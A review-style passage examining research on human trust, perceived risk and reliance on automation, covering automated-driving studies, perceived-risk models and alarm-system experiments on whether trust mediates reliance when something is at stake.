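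Suppose an algorithm's sales forecasts are always wrong by 10 units, while a manager's are perfect half the time and wrong by 22 units the other half. The manager's average error is 11 units, so the algorithm is more accurate on average. But if a person's dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, it averages about 2.3 with the manager and 3.2 with the algorithm, so she prefers the manager for his chance of being exactly right. This choice loses her money on average if every unit of error costs the same amount, but it is a good choice if only a perfect forecast is useful.

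Elder et al. (2022) studied AI advice under uncertainty in *Knowing When to Pass*. Participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on the results. One group had a highly reliable AI adviser, another had a less reliable one, and a third had none. The advice improved performance but had little effect on how much risk participants took, and they gave it less weight than it deserved.

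The more reliable adviser increased accuracy, mainly because people were more likely to follow its advice to pass, though not its advice to bet. The payment scheme encouraged betting, so participants may have been ready to bet anyway and learned more from advice against it. All groups had the same payment scheme, so the experiment shows how reliability affects the use of advice when money is at stake, but not how raising the stakes affects it.

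### Whether automation changes risk-taking

Automation may also affect how much risk people are willing to take. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, studied this with a game in which participants inflate a balloon on a screen. Each pump earns a little money, but if the balloon bursts, the participant loses the money earned on that balloon. More pumps usually mean more risk, so Chen and Zhang counted pumps on balloons that did not burst.

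In the first experiment, 55 students pressed a key for each pump in some rounds. In others, they started the inflation and the computer added a pump every 0.3 seconds until they pressed a key to stop. They averaged 17.0 pumps by hand and 14.8 with automation, so automation made them more cautious.

The automatic version also added time pressure, because the computer kept pumping until the participant stopped it, whereas in the manual version the balloon was safe while she thought. Someone who worried about reacting too slowly would stop earlier in the automatic version even if she were willing to take just as much risk in both. Stopping early cost her a little money. The balloons burst at a random point between the 2nd and 45th pump, and if all these points were equally likely, stopping after 22 or 23 pumps would earn the most, an average of 11.5 hundredths of a yuan per balloon, compared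 with about 10.8 for stopping after 17 and 10.2 for stopping after 15.

The second experiment, with 43 students, always used automatic pumping and varied how the inflation began. At one extreme the computer started it at a random time, and at the other the participant chose the moment and the key. After each balloon, participants rated how much in control they felt. Their average rating rose from 3.8 to 5.1 out of 7 as they gained influence over the start. They averaged 20.5 pumps when the computer decided everything about the start and 21.7 when they chose the moment but not the key.

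Chen and Zhang conclude that automation reduces risk-taking by reducing the sense of control. The statistical analysis is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. Participants rated their control after they knew how the round had gone, so a successful long inflation could have made them feel more in control. The difference in pumps was also small, about 5%.

A third experiment added a warning system. When the warning worked, it appeared once the balloon reached about half its capacity. It worked in 80%, 50% or 20% of rounds, and participants knew which rate applied. The 51 students averaged 37.4 pumps with the most reliable warnings, 34.6 with the middle rate and 32.5 with the least reliable. Chen and Zhang interpret the increase in pumps with reliability as greater risk-taking.

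But a warning is useful information about when the balloon will burst. It appears at between 45% and 55% of capacity, so a balloon that triggers it at the 30th pump will not burst before about the 54th. A participant who has learned this can safely keep pumping well past the point where she would otherwise stop. The number of burst balloons did not differ significantly between the three levels of reliability, which suggests that people with more reliable warnings pumped more because they could better predict when the balloon would burst. The number of pumps alone therefore cannot show whether a person accepted more risk or faced less of it.

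## Perceived risk and reliance in automated driving

Researchers studying driving can measure the danger a person faces and the danger she perceives at the same time. A simulator or a car with extra sensors records the movement of nearby vehicles several times a second, so researchers can match a change in perceived risk to the event that caused it. Drivers also learn within seconds whether a car cutting in ahead of them led to a collision, whereas a pharmacist may never learn that an error reached a patient.

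Researchers often describe the danger from the vehicle ahead by time headway and time to collision. *Time headway* is the gap divided by the driver's own speed, and *time to collision* is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. A car travelling at 100 km/h, 25 metres behind another, has a headway of 0.9 seconds. If both cars keep the same speed, they will never collide. If the car ahead slows to 60 km/h, they will collide in 2.25 seconds unless someone brakes or steers.

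Drivers can report perceived risk by pressing a sensor harder as they feel less safe, or by giving a numerical rating after each event. Researchers also record heart rate, pupil size and skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. These measurements don't require the driver's attention, but factors other than perceived risk also affect them. Pupils react to light, for example, and physical effort raises the heart rate.

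### Merging vehicles in a simulator

*Modelling perceived risk and trust in driving automation* (He, Stapel and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with 25 drivers aged 24 to 76. The simulated car kept its lane and its distance on a motorway while the drivers supervised it, as they must with *Level 2* automation. About once a minute, a vehicle joined the motorway and moved into the gap ahead, and the traffic in front then braked to 60 km/h. The researchers combined three initial gaps (5, 15 and 25 metres) with three strengths of braking (2, 5 and 8 m/s²), and added an event with hard braking but no merging. Each driver experienced all ten events twice.

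Drivers showed their perceived risk from 0 to 10 by pressing a sensor on the steering wheel. After each event they also said how dangerous it had been and how far they trusted the automation. A regression on the spoken ratings gave this formula:

perceived risk = 9.384 − 2.473 × ln(*g*) + 0.201 × *b* − 0.038 × *y* + 0.470 × *f*

Here *g* is the smallest gap in metres, *b* is the braking strength, *y* is the number of years the person has held a licence, and *f* is 1 for women and 0 for men. For a man who has held a licence for ten years, the formula gives these ratings.

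| Smallest gap | Braking at 2 m/s² | Braking at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 20 metres | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10 metres | 3.7 | 4.9 |
| 5 metres | 5.4 | 6.6 |

Halving the gap adds about 1.7 points, whether it shrinks from 20 metres to 10 or from 10 to 5. The formula does not separate likelihood from severity, because harder braking by the vehicle ahead makes a collision both more likely and more violent.

The formula accounts for 94% of the variance in the average ratings of the events, but only 49% of the variance in individual ratings. Its typical error for a single rating is about 1.8 points. A designer can therefore use it to predict which events most people will find risky, but it predicts one driver's feelings poorly. When the researchers repeated the experiment with five people, three of whom had already taken part, it accounted for 36% of the variance. They had also left out three drivers whose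 cars came extremely close to the vehicle ahead, so the formula may not hold for events that seem to end in a crash.

Trust depended on much the same things. It was lower after events with a short time to collision and hard braking, and average trust and average perceived risk correlated at −0.92 across the events. Part of this correlation probably arises because the trust question asked drivers to judge the automation by its previous performance, so they rated both trust and risk on the same few seconds. The automation also contributed to the danger by reacting to a merging vehicle only when the vehicle's centre had crossed the lane marking, which gave drivers who noticed this delay a reason to trust the automation less.

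The one difference between the two ratings was that trust was about 0.4 points higher the second time drivers met an event, whereas repetition did not significantly predict perceived risk. This would be expected if trust builds up with experience while perceived risk depends on the immediate danger, although the 0.4-point increase is small.

In the simulator, the peak sensor pressure in each event, averaged over drivers, correlated at 0.98 with the spoken rating. The seven people who braked at least once perceived more risk and trusted the automation less than the others. Bodily responses were much less useful than pressure or braking. Heart rate rose after the events, but not more after the dangerous ones, and drivers' pupils did not widen more in the events they rated as riskier (*r* = 0.03).

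### The same sensor on real roads

Stapel, Gentner and Happee (2022), in *On-road trust and perceived risk in Level 2 automation*, used this method on public roads near Delft and Rotterdam. Thirty people drove a Toyota Corolla on quiet and busy motorways and on a winding road, partly by hand and partly with automation that kept the distance to the car ahead and helped with steering. Every 40 seconds, an experimenter asked how much they trusted the situation and, when the automation was on, the automation itself.

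The sensor was much less reliable on the road. Half of the drivers said they sometimes forgot to press it, half said they sometimes pressed it late, and only eight had no difficulty. In the simulator they only had to watch and report, but on the road they also had to drive. Sensor readings showed no difference in perceived risk between manual and automated driving or between types of road, but with so many missed presses, a real difference could have gone undetected.

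The spoken ratings of trust were more informative. Converted to percentages, drivers rated their trust in the situation at 85% when they drove by hand and 84% with the automation on, and their trust in the automation at 75%. Trust in the situation was about three points lower on the busy motorway than on the quiet one, but trust in the automation did not change measurably. People can evidently judge the difficulty of the road separately from the quality of the system, as the distinction between situational and relational risk requires.

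The study also shows how actual and perceived risk can differ. On quiet motorways, drivers had a headway below 0.8 seconds about 81 times an hour when driving by hand and 11 times with the automation. They signalled risk in only 3% of these moments. They signalled it in 5% of the moments when the time to collision fell below three seconds, which were no rarer with the automation. Stapel and colleagues conclude that the automation reduced a danger that drivers hardly notice. This is plausible, because a driver who follows closely at a constant speed does not see the car ahead getting nearer, although she would have little time to react if it braked. She may therefore give the automation little credit for keeping a longer distance. However, the forgotten presses make both percentages too low, and the difference between them is small.

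Drivers' behaviour did not reveal their trust from moment to moment either. While the automation controlled their speed, they kept a foot on or above a pedal 66% of the time, but a driver's foot position did not change with her trust. They also steered against the automation about three times a minute, and those who did so more often did not report less trust after the drive.

Stapel and colleagues tested at three levels whether bodily responses could replace the ratings. Over whole stretches of road, only 5 of 13 measures differed between conditions, and some changed in an unexpected direction. Heart rate, for example, was lower on the busy motorway than on the quiet one, probably because drivers always reached the busy one later.

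Averaged over many risky events, skin conductance rose when drivers signalled risk, braked hard or came close to a collision. In hard braking it peaked 1.25 seconds before the car slowed most sharply, which suggests that it reflected alarm rather than the effort of pressing the pedal. But the rise could be distinguished from ordinary variation in fewer than half of the individual events.

To detect single risky events, the researchers trained a neural network on ten-second recordings of skin conductance, heart rate and pupil size. It recognised 59% of risky events and 64% of uneventful periods, compared with 50% of each by guessing. Suppose a car used this network to detect frightened drivers and 50 of every 1,000 ten-second periods were risky. It would detect about 29 of them but also raise about 345 false alarms, so only one alarm in 13 would be right. Some of the network's errors may come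 from late and accidental presses in its training data. But even with perfect ratings, it could not have learned much from events that produced no bodily response.

### Estimating perceived risk over time

A rating after each event does not show when perceived risk rose or how long it lasted. Several models estimate perceived risk continuously from the vehicles' movements, so that an automated car could predict which manoeuvres will frighten its passengers.

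The *driving risk field* model of Kolekar and colleagues (2020) multiplies the driver's own estimate of probability by severity at every point on the road ahead and adds up the results. The probability falls with distance, both ahead and to the side. Kolekar and colleagues calibrated the model in a simulator, where people steered around obstacles that suddenly appeared and rated how much steering each one required. The effects of probability and severity cannot be separated using these ratings, because doubling all the probabilities and halving all the severities would give the same totals.

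He, Happee and Wang (2023), in *A new computational perceived risk model for automated vehicles*, replace probability with difficulty. Their model follows Fuller's theory that people feel at risk when the driving task becomes hard. It calculates how much a car would have to change its speed and direction to avoid a potential collision:

perceived risk = difficulty of avoiding a collision × weight for speed

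The weight grows with the car's own speed, because a faster crash does more harm. The difficulty accounts for uncertainty. Because another vehicle might brake suddenly and the driver's own car might not steer precisely, the model requires a larger correction than the current movements alone would. On two datasets, the model generally predicted people's ratings better than three other models, including the driving risk field and a continuous version of the formula for merging vehicles, but took longer to compute.

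Ratings of a whole event can also hide differences in how perceived risk changes over time. Suppose people rate the most dangerous moment in each of two six-second clips as 6. In the first clip, perceived risk jumps to 6 for one second and is otherwise 1, so it averages about 1.8. In the second, it stays at 6 throughout. A passenger might find the second ride far more unpleasant, even though both clips get the same rating.

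*Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) used 141,628 ratings of short clips, collected online from 2,164 people, to recover these differences. The researchers assumed that each manoeuvre produces a wave of perceived risk that rises quickly and falls slowly, and they took the shape of this wave from continuous risk ratings made in a simulator. They then used a program to find the combination of waves that best fitted the ratings of successive clips.

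The researchers checked the method on nine simulated merging events that they had not used to determine the shape. The reconstructed curves differed from people's continuous ratings by only about 0.3 points on a ten-point scale. But the researchers gave the program the true values at the beginning and end of each event, and they tested it on only one of the four kinds of traffic in the online study. The check therefore supports the method more for merging vehicles than for the other three. Pupil size tended to change about 0.4 seconds before the reconstructed risk, and heart rate about 2.5 seconds after it, but the peak in neither measure was significantly related to the peak in risk. Bodily responses may therefore help to show when people perceive a risk, even if they don't help much in measuring how great it seems.

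### When drivers switch the automation off

None of these models predicts reliance. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, add this step. Their model updates a person's trust, perceived risk and mental workload every second and uses them to predict whether the automation is on or off. It is a hybrid because the first three vary continuously, while reliance has only two values. Perceived risk follows the equation

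*R*(next second) = *a* × *R*(now) + *b* × *d* + *c*

Here *d* is 1 when the road is difficult and 0 otherwise, *a* determines how long earlier risk persists, *b* is the effect of the difficult road, and *c* is a constant. Trust and workload follow equations of the same form with their own values. The model predicts that a driver will use the automation if at least one of three conditions holds:

- her trust is above her personal threshold
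- her perceived risk is below her threshold
- her workload is above her threshold

Suppose *a* = 0.95, *b* = 0.02 and *c* = 0.01 for a driver whose trust and workload are both below their thresholds. On an easy road, her perceived risk settles at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. When she enters a construction zone, it rises towards 0.6. If her threshold is 0.4, she takes over after 14 seconds. A driver with the same starting and final levels but *a* = 0.98 would take over after 35 seconds, because her perceived risk changes more slowly.

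Mayer and colleagues' rule compares trust with risk, although the two have no common unit. Setting a separate threshold for each avoids this problem. But under the new rule, oddly, a driver whose trust is above its threshold will keep the automation on no matter how much danger she perceives, and a driver who sees little risk will use automation she distrusts. Jeevanandam and Jain assumed this rule and did not compare it with alternatives.

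They fitted the model to data from 16 people aged 19 to 31, who each drove through a simulated city with several construction zones. The simulated car had *Level 3* automation, which lets drivers do other things but requires them to take over on request. The researchers still asked participants to keep paying attention. The automation never failed, but participants did not know that it wouldn't. They could switch it on and off as they liked, and they expected a $5 bonus for driving without an accident or traffic violation. At intersections, they rated their trust, perceived risk and workload.

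With separate values for each person, the model was right more than 80% of the time about whether 13 of the 16 participants had the automation on. It also came close to the trust, perceived risk and workload ratings of nine participants. Trust crossed its threshold for nine people, perceived risk for five and workload for one. Perceived risk generally changed fastest and trust slowest. Construction zones tended to lower trust and raise perceived risk and workload.

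The accuracy for reliance overstates how well the model predicts it, because people don't often switch automation on or off. For one participant, none of the three quantities ever crossed its threshold, so the model made the same prediction throughout the drive and was still right 90% of the time. A better test uses the first half of a drive to predict the second. Jeevanandam and Jain did this for the seven people whom the model had fitted well. The model's accuracy for reliance was more than 80% for four of them but only about 40% for two.

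The measure of perceived risk also makes the results hard to interpret. The question "What is the current risk of an accident?" does not distinguish the risk with the automation from the risk without it. A driver who takes over because she fears the automation may immediately feel safer and report less risk. The model would then predict that she switches the automation back on, although her opinion of it has not changed. Asking drivers to rate the risk of an accident in the next minute separately with and without the automation would solve this problem.

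### Rain, swerves and a possible loss of pay

Jeevanandam and Jain varied the difficulty of the road to see how drivers' states changed. Ebinger and colleagues instead set out to vary risk, and found large effects on both trust and reliance. Their 40 participants, aged 19 to 52, each drove the same 33 kilometres of simulated motorway three times with Level 3 automation. They could watch YouTube on a tablet while the car drove, but they remained responsible for safety. They rated their current trust in the system eight times per drive, on a scale from 1 to 7.

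The first drive took place in sunshine with highly reliable automation. The second, high-risk drive had heavy rain, four slight swerves and half of the payment apparently at stake.

| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.32 | 3.32 |
| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The last two are based on 34 and 33 participants, respectively. Ebinger and colleagues conclude that drivers respond appropriately to risk. Participants clearly noticed that something had changed, and they relied on the automation less.

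The swerves are the biggest problem for this conclusion, because they are evidence of how well the system steers. A driver who sees the car drift towards the lane marking has reason to trust it less, even on a dry, empty road where drifting poses no danger. Drivers also gave one rating 10 seconds after each swerve and another 90 seconds after it, so half of the ratings in the high-risk drive came while the swerve was still fresh in their minds. This probably made the average rating lower than it would have been at random moments.

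The third drive showed that swerving alone can greatly reduce trust. It had no bad weather or threat to payment, but the car twice swerved strongly towards the next lane for about 20 seconds, either early or late in the drive. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which was not a significant difference. These swerves were much more alarming than the slight ones, so they do not show how much of the earlier fall in trust the slight swerves caused. In the Michigan experiment, however, unreliable warnings significantly lowered trust but fog did not, which also makes the car's behaviour a more likely cause than the weather.

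In the group with the early failure, trust recovered once the automation worked properly again, but more slowly than it had fallen. Drivers watched the road more after the failure and then returned to the video.

The high-risk drive also always came second. Ebinger and colleagues argue that this could only have weakened their result, because trust usually grows as people use a system. But that argument depends on participants thinking they were using the same system, and the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the automation. A participant may have compared a faultless first version with a second one that could not keep to the middle of its lane, and trusted the second less for that reason. People may also have looked at the tablet less in the second drive because they had grown tired of the videos.

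The payment could also have affected reliance, because participants who thought it depended on their *own* driving had a reason to take the wheel, whatever they thought of the automation. Ebinger and colleagues report no ratings of perceived risk, so it is also unclear how much riskier the second drive felt and which change was responsible.

The fall in trust from 5.72 to 3.77 therefore cannot be attributed to severity. A study could separate the causes with eight drives, one for each combination of good or bad weather, steady or swerving steering, and fixed or performance-based pay. If each participant completed two or three drives in random order and believed that the system was always the same, the researchers could estimate the effect of each change. If higher stakes alone reduce reliance but not trust, as in the experiment with the virtual ramps, pay should affect only the number of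 takeovers, while swerving should affect both takeovers and trust.

### Risk information and visible errors

*The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025) separated information about risk from the car's behaviour. It randomly divided 70 people, mostly young adults, into three groups. One group learned that self-driving vehicles have 9.1 accidents per million miles, compared with 4.1 for human drivers. Another learned that human error causes 94% of serious crashes and that self-driving vehicles could save lives. The third received no such information. Everyone then watched two recordings of real rides in a self-driving car. In one, the car drove faultlessly. In the other, it failed to get through a construction zone and received wrong guidance from its remote support team.

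Information about the car's risks had a large effect on trust before participants saw the recordings, accounting for about 43% of the variance. After the recordings, it had no significant effect on trust or perceived risk, whereas the car's errors strongly affected both. Average trust was about 5.2 out of 7 after the faultless ride and 3.4 after the ride with errors, while average perceived risk was about 3.8 and 5.2, respectively. Avetisyan and colleagues conclude that what people see a car do matters more than what they have heard about its risks.

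This is credible for a car that makes obvious mistakes, but the information may have been a weak test of perceived risk. The researchers checked its effect by asking about trust and measured perceived risk only after the recordings, so the information may not have changed perceived risk much. The high-risk group's text was also ambiguous. Participants read that injuries in accidents with self-driving vehicles are less serious, but also that there are more injuries per crash (0.36 compared with 0.25). By these figures, self-driving vehicles cause about three times as many injuries per mile, yet a reader could remember mainly that the injuries are mild. In *No Risk No Trust*, by contrast, prior information about a system's reliability was still associated with people's trust in it.

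The researchers also asked about 19 emotions, which they grouped into confidence, anxiety, hostility and loneliness. In separate analyses, confidence accounted for 47% of the effect of the car's errors on trust, anxiety for 18% and hostility for 11%. The figure for confidence is hard to interpret as the influence of an emotion, because the group included the words "confident" and "secure", and saying that one feels confident and secure in a car is close to saying that one trusts it. Participants also rated their emotions and their trust at the same time, so trust may have influenced the emotions as much as the reverse.

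Errors raised the average heart rate but had no significant effect on average skin conductance. Skin conductance had responded to risky events more clearly than heart rate on the road. These conflicting results are another reason not to treat any single bodily response as a measure of perceived risk.

### From simulators to real roads

Simulators let researchers show every driver the same danger, even a car that cuts in five metres ahead and brakes hard, and change one thing at a time. If people in a simulator trust automation less after it swerves, drivers on real roads probably will too, because drivers can infer the same thing about the system from the swerve in both places.

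The size of an effect is much less certain. Nobody in a simulator can be hurt, and in the merging experiment the simulator did not move, so drivers saw the braking but didn't feel it. These differences should make people feel less at risk than they would on a real road. But drivers also faced 20 alarming events in a single session and gave a rating after each, which may have made them more alert to danger than usual.

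The two Dutch studies suggest that exact perceived-risk scores from a simulator do not transfer to real roads. At 100 km/h, a headway below 0.8 seconds means a gap of less than about 22 metres. If the vehicle ahead brakes even gently, the formula from the simulator gives a perceived risk of at least 1.7 out of 10 for a man who has held a licence for ten years. On real roads, drivers signalled no risk in 97% of moments with a headway this short. Some had forgotten to press the sensor, and often the vehicle ahead was not braking, but many drivers were probably used to following closely and perceived no risk.

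Studies on real roads have the opposite limitation, because ordinary traffic is seldom dangerous enough to show how people react to serious risk. Trust in the situation differed by only three percentage points between the quiet and the busy motorway, but by about a third of the scale between Ebinger and colleagues' two drives. When something alarming does happen on the road, it happens to only one driver. Drivers also met different amounts of traffic, which makes them harder to compare.

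Researchers could connect the simulator and road evidence by having the same people use the same automation in both settings and rate events that are safe enough for a real road, such as a car merging 25 metres ahead. If perceived risk rose equally steeply in both settings as the gap shrank, the simulator's results for a five-metre gap would be easier to believe. If people reacted much less on the road, the simulator could still show which events seem riskier than others, but a manufacturer should not use its ratings to decide how closely an automated car may follow.

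## Whether trust predicts reliance only when something is at stake

In Ebinger and colleagues' driving simulator, trust and reliance both fell in the high-risk drive. People on the high virtual ramp checked more but did not trust the aid less. Neither result shows how closely a person's reliance follows her own trust, or whether this depends on what she could lose. One argument is that trust should predict reliance only when people have something to lose. When an error has no consequences, as in the training room, a pharmacist has no reason to let her doubts guide what she does. If this is right, experiments without risk understate how much trust matters in a hospital or a cockpit.

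Trust plausibly matters more to reliance when people have something to lose, but the claim that it matters only then is too strong. People may act on their doubts even when an error has no consequences for them, because they take pride in doing a task well or because the researcher has asked them to be accurate.

Even this weaker claim probably holds only up to a point. In the pharmacy illustration, a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. Suppose two pharmacists use the same software, but one trusts it more because she thinks it errs in 1% of cases, while the other thinks 5%. If both minimise their expected loss, they behave as follows.

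| Cost of an error, in minutes of work | Pharmacist who expects 1% errors | Pharmacist who expects 5% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | follows | follows |
| 100 | follows | checks |
| 1,000 | checks | checks |

Trust makes a difference only in the middle row. Neither pharmacist checks when the consequences of an error are minor, and both check when they are severe. Raising the stakes can therefore strengthen or weaken the link between trust and reliance, depending on how high the stakes already were. This may be why the link between trust and monitoring was weaker in the Michigan fog.

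### Mediation and moderation

Most studies of this question test for *mediation*, in which one thing affects another by way of a third. For example, a more reliable alarm may raise people's trust, which may lead them to act on more alarms. In *moderation*, the size of an effect depends on something else. The argument about risk combines the two: trust mediates the effect of reliability on behaviour, but only when people have something to lose.

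Researchers estimate how much of an effect passes through trust by multiplying two numbers:

indirect effect = *a* × *b*

Here *a* is the change in trust that a change in reliability produces, and *b* is the difference in behaviour that goes with one more point of trust when reliability stays the same. Suppose a pharmacy improves its software so that 90% of its alerts are correct instead of 60%. The pharmacists' trust rises by 2 points, and each point goes with acting on another 5% of all alerts, so the indirect effect is 2 × 5 = 10 percentage points. If the share of alerts they act on rises by 30 percentage points, the other 20 did not come through trust. Perhaps the pharmacists noticed fewer false alarms and responded to that directly. If the argument is right, *b* should be close to zero when nothing is at stake.

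Mediation is a stricter requirement than prediction. If trust and behaviour both follow reliability closely, trust can predict behaviour quite well without influencing it. Researchers can assign people to a reliable or unreliable system but not to a level of trust, so *b*, the estimated effect of trust on behaviour, may reflect some other difference between trusting and distrustful people.

### The threat of a longer session

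*The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (Chancey, 2016), a dissertation, names two conditions under which a system's errors should affect behaviour through trust. The operator must face a salient choice about whether to depend on the system, and must recognise the risk of *not* depending on it. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* (Chancey, Bliss, Yamani and Handley, 2017), the journal article on the same experiment, refers instead to an element of risk in depending on the system. These are different risks, since ignoring a true alarm is a different mistake from acting on a false one. But the experiment threatened participants with a penalty for poor performance in general, so either mistake could have worried them.

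The 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. Each used the system at both 90% and 60% reliability. Its errors were mainly false alarms for some participants and mainly misses for others. Half of the participants, the high-risk group, were told that poor performance would prolong the session without further pay.

Participants rated their trust on the three bases that Lee and See describe: *performance* (what the automation does), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (why its designers made it). A pharmacist might think that her software catches most errors (performance) and was made to protect patients (purpose) without knowing how it calculates a dose (process).

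False alarms affected only compliance with the system's alarms, while misses affected only reliance on its silence. Trust mediated the effect of false alarms on compliance. When the researchers analyzed the risk groups separately, they found this mediation only in the high-risk group, where the mediator was trust in the system's purpose.

Misses reduced reliance, but there was no sign that trust was involved. A Bayesian analysis, which can weigh evidence against an effect as well as for it, favoured the conclusion that trust did not mediate the reduction. This could be because trust affects reliance only when people face a salient choice. A pharmacist who sees an alert has to decide whether to telephone the doctor. When she sees none, she may hand over the medicine without considering whether the software has missed something, so her opinion of the software does not affect what she does.

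One result complicates this explanation. In the high-risk group, *false alarms* affected reliance through trust in the system's process, even though they did not change reliance overall. Both can be true if false alarms have two effects that cancel out. They might make people trust the system less and so watch the instruments more during silences, but also take up time people would otherwise spend watching. Trust may therefore play some part in how people respond to silence, but apparently not in how they react to misses.

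### One significant group and one that is not

The experiment is the most direct evidence that risk changes the role of trust, but finding a significant effect in one group but not in another does not prove that the groups differ. For example, if trust correlated with compliance at 0.32 among 44 people under high risk and at 0.22 among 44 under low risk, only the first correlation would be statistically significant (*p* = 0.03 and *p* = 0.15, respectively). Yet if the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would still arise by chance about 60% of the time.

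A convincing result requires testing whether the two groups' correlations differ, which takes many participants. To have an 80% chance of telling a true correlation of 0.3 from one of 0.1, a study would need about 360 people in each group. Chancey and colleagues had 44 in each, and only some of those used a system prone to false alarms. Testing everyone at both levels of reliability added some precision, but probably not enough to make up for a sample one-eighth the size.

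Some of the significant results could also be due to chance, because there were 12 possible indirect effects of false alarms, given three bases of trust, two kinds of response and two risk groups. If none of these effects existed and the tests were independent, the chance of finding at least two significant results would be about 12%. Chancey had predicted that trust would mediate the effect of false alarms, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the result on compliance. But the mediator was purpose for compliance and process for reliance, and it would be unwise to build a theory on that difference before someone repeats the experiment.

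The threatened loss, an hour of unpaid time, was also mild, whereas a pilot who ignores a true warning may die. If trust begins to predict reliance at such low stakes, it should do so in many ordinary jobs, but the pharmacy table shows why nobody can assume that the relationship keeps getting stronger as the stakes rise.

### No mediation with money at stake

Supporters of the argument can cite two earlier studies that did not vary risk and found little evidence that trust mediated people's responses to alarm systems. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey (2010) report that Bustamante (2009) found little evidence that trust mediated the effect of an alarm system's characteristics on responses, and their own study reached a similar result. If participants in both studies had nothing to lose, the argument would explain why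 trust did not guide their responses.

But Wiczorek and Manzey's 56 participants did have money at stake. They received €7 for taking part and could earn up to €8 more by performing well. They earned €13.10 on average, so about €6 depended on their performance. The study is therefore a poor example of an experiment without risk. If anything, it is evidence against the argument, because the researchers found no mediation even with money at stake.

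Participants ran a simulated chemical plant. A container arrived every eight seconds, and a red light served as the alarm for faulty contents. Participants decided whether to repair each container while also calculating orders for chemicals. They could not check an alarm against any other information. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and each correct order earned 1.5. Each of five groups used an alarm that was correct 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. Everyone first practised on 100 containers, with a sound to mark each mistake.

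People responded to more than 90% of alarms when these were correct 70% or 90% of the time. With less reliable alarms, the response rate was close to the reliability they perceived. Wiczorek and Manzey conclude that people worked out the most efficient strategy instead of acting on their trust. This makes sense under the payment rules, because when only one alarm in ten is correct, repairing the container loses an average of 1.6 points and ignoring the alarm gains 1.6. Someone who has learned from practice that most alarms are false can decide what to do without forming any further opinion of the system.

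Their result does not mean that trust was unrelated to behaviour. Trust correlated with the response rate at 0.35, perceived reliability correlated with it at 0.65, and trust and perceived reliability correlated with each other at 0.30. These three figures make it possible to work out how trust relates to behaviour among people who perceive the same reliability:

*b* = (0.35 − 0.65 × 0.30) / (1 − 0.30²) = 0.17

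The indirect effect is 0.30 × 0.17, or about 0.05, out of a total effect of 0.65. By this estimate, trust accounted for at most a small part of the effect. But with 56 people, the 95% confidence interval for *b* runs from about −0.04 to 0.38, a range that includes both no effect and a fairly substantial one, so "no mediation" here means that the researchers did not detect any.

Trust ratings were lowest when alarms were correct half the time, and higher when alarms were nearly always wrong or nearly always right. Wiczorek and Manzey suggest that people were rating how predictable the alarms were. An alarm that is wrong nine times out of ten is predictable, and the sensible response is to ignore it. High trust could therefore go with high compliance in one group and low compliance in another. A standard mediation analysis assumes linear relationships, so it would average the two patterns and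 show little effect.

A comparison between this study and the flight simulator experiment cannot show the effect of risk either, because the two differed in task, participants and range of reliability. They also measured trust differently, one by a mark on a 20-centimetre line and the other by a questionnaire about three bases of trust. Any of these differences could explain why only one found mediation.

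### Higher trust with a demanding task

Risk might also change trust itself. Sato and colleagues (2020) used a threat much like Chancey's in another flight simulation. They analysed data from 38 of their 40 participants, who used a joystick to keep a moving target inside a square and watched four engine gauges with the help of a warning system. In each 20-minute block, the system gave 14 correct warnings and 6 false alarms. The researchers told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly, though nobody had to. The threat raised perceived risk, which averaged 44 in this group and 30 in the other on a scale from 5 to 60.

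Everyone did an easier and a harder version of the joystick task. The table shows average scores on the part of the questionnaire about trust in the system's performance.

| | Easier joystick task | Harder joystick task |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 46.3 | 42.8 |
| High risk | 45.2 | 48.5 |

Risk had no clear effect on trust overall, but with the harder task, the high-risk group trusted the system more than the low-risk group did. There was moderate evidence that the effect of risk depended on the task, as the data were 4.6 times as likely if it did than if it did not. The pattern was weaker for trust in the system's process, and there was no good evidence of it for trust in its purpose.

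Sato and colleagues describe this as higher trust under high workload, but participants reported almost the same workload in both versions of the task, 49.8 and 51.7 points on a scale from 6 to 126. They did look back from the gauges to the joystick display more often during the harder version, which may have required quicker hand movements without feeling more demanding overall.

The experiment does not test whether trust guides behaviour more under risk, since the researchers did not analyse mediation. They found higher trust under risk but no measurable difference in performance or in where people looked. One would not expect this if risk made people act on their trust, but the evidence on behaviour was mostly too weak to show either an effect or its absence.

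### Trust as a mediator without a threat

A better counterexample is Chancey's own earlier study, *The Role of Trust as a Mediator Between System Characteristics and Response Behaviors* (Chancey, Bliss, Proaps and Madhavan, 2015). It also combined a flight simulation with a warning system, and it varied the system's reliability (90% or 60%) and main type of error (false alarms or misses), but not risk. Trust partly mediated the effect of reliability on how often people agreed with the system, but not on how quickly they responded. The researchers measured trust halfway through the session so that the measurement came before some of the behaviour that trust was meant to explain.

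This experiment had 44 participants, as many as the low-risk group of 2017. Both used a similar task with no threat, but trust mediated an effect only in this experiment. The outcome measures also differed, because agreement with the system covers responses to silence as well as to alarms. These results suggest that the missing effect in the low-risk group may be due as much to chance and the choice of measure as to the absence of risk.

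Other researchers have found that trust affects behaviour but do not present risk as a condition. Schwark and Rice, in *An affect-trust (A-T) model with regards to technological errors*, describe trust as a mediator between automation errors and behaviour, based on earlier research. Stephanie Drzakowski had 253 students search X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives in a simulated airport, where they could choose to use an automatic screener. Students who trusted the screener more used it more. The less the students felt they could lose, the more this result counts against the argument that trust predicts reliance only when something is at stake. They could not endanger a real flight, but some may have taken the simulated check seriously and not wanted to let a weapon through.

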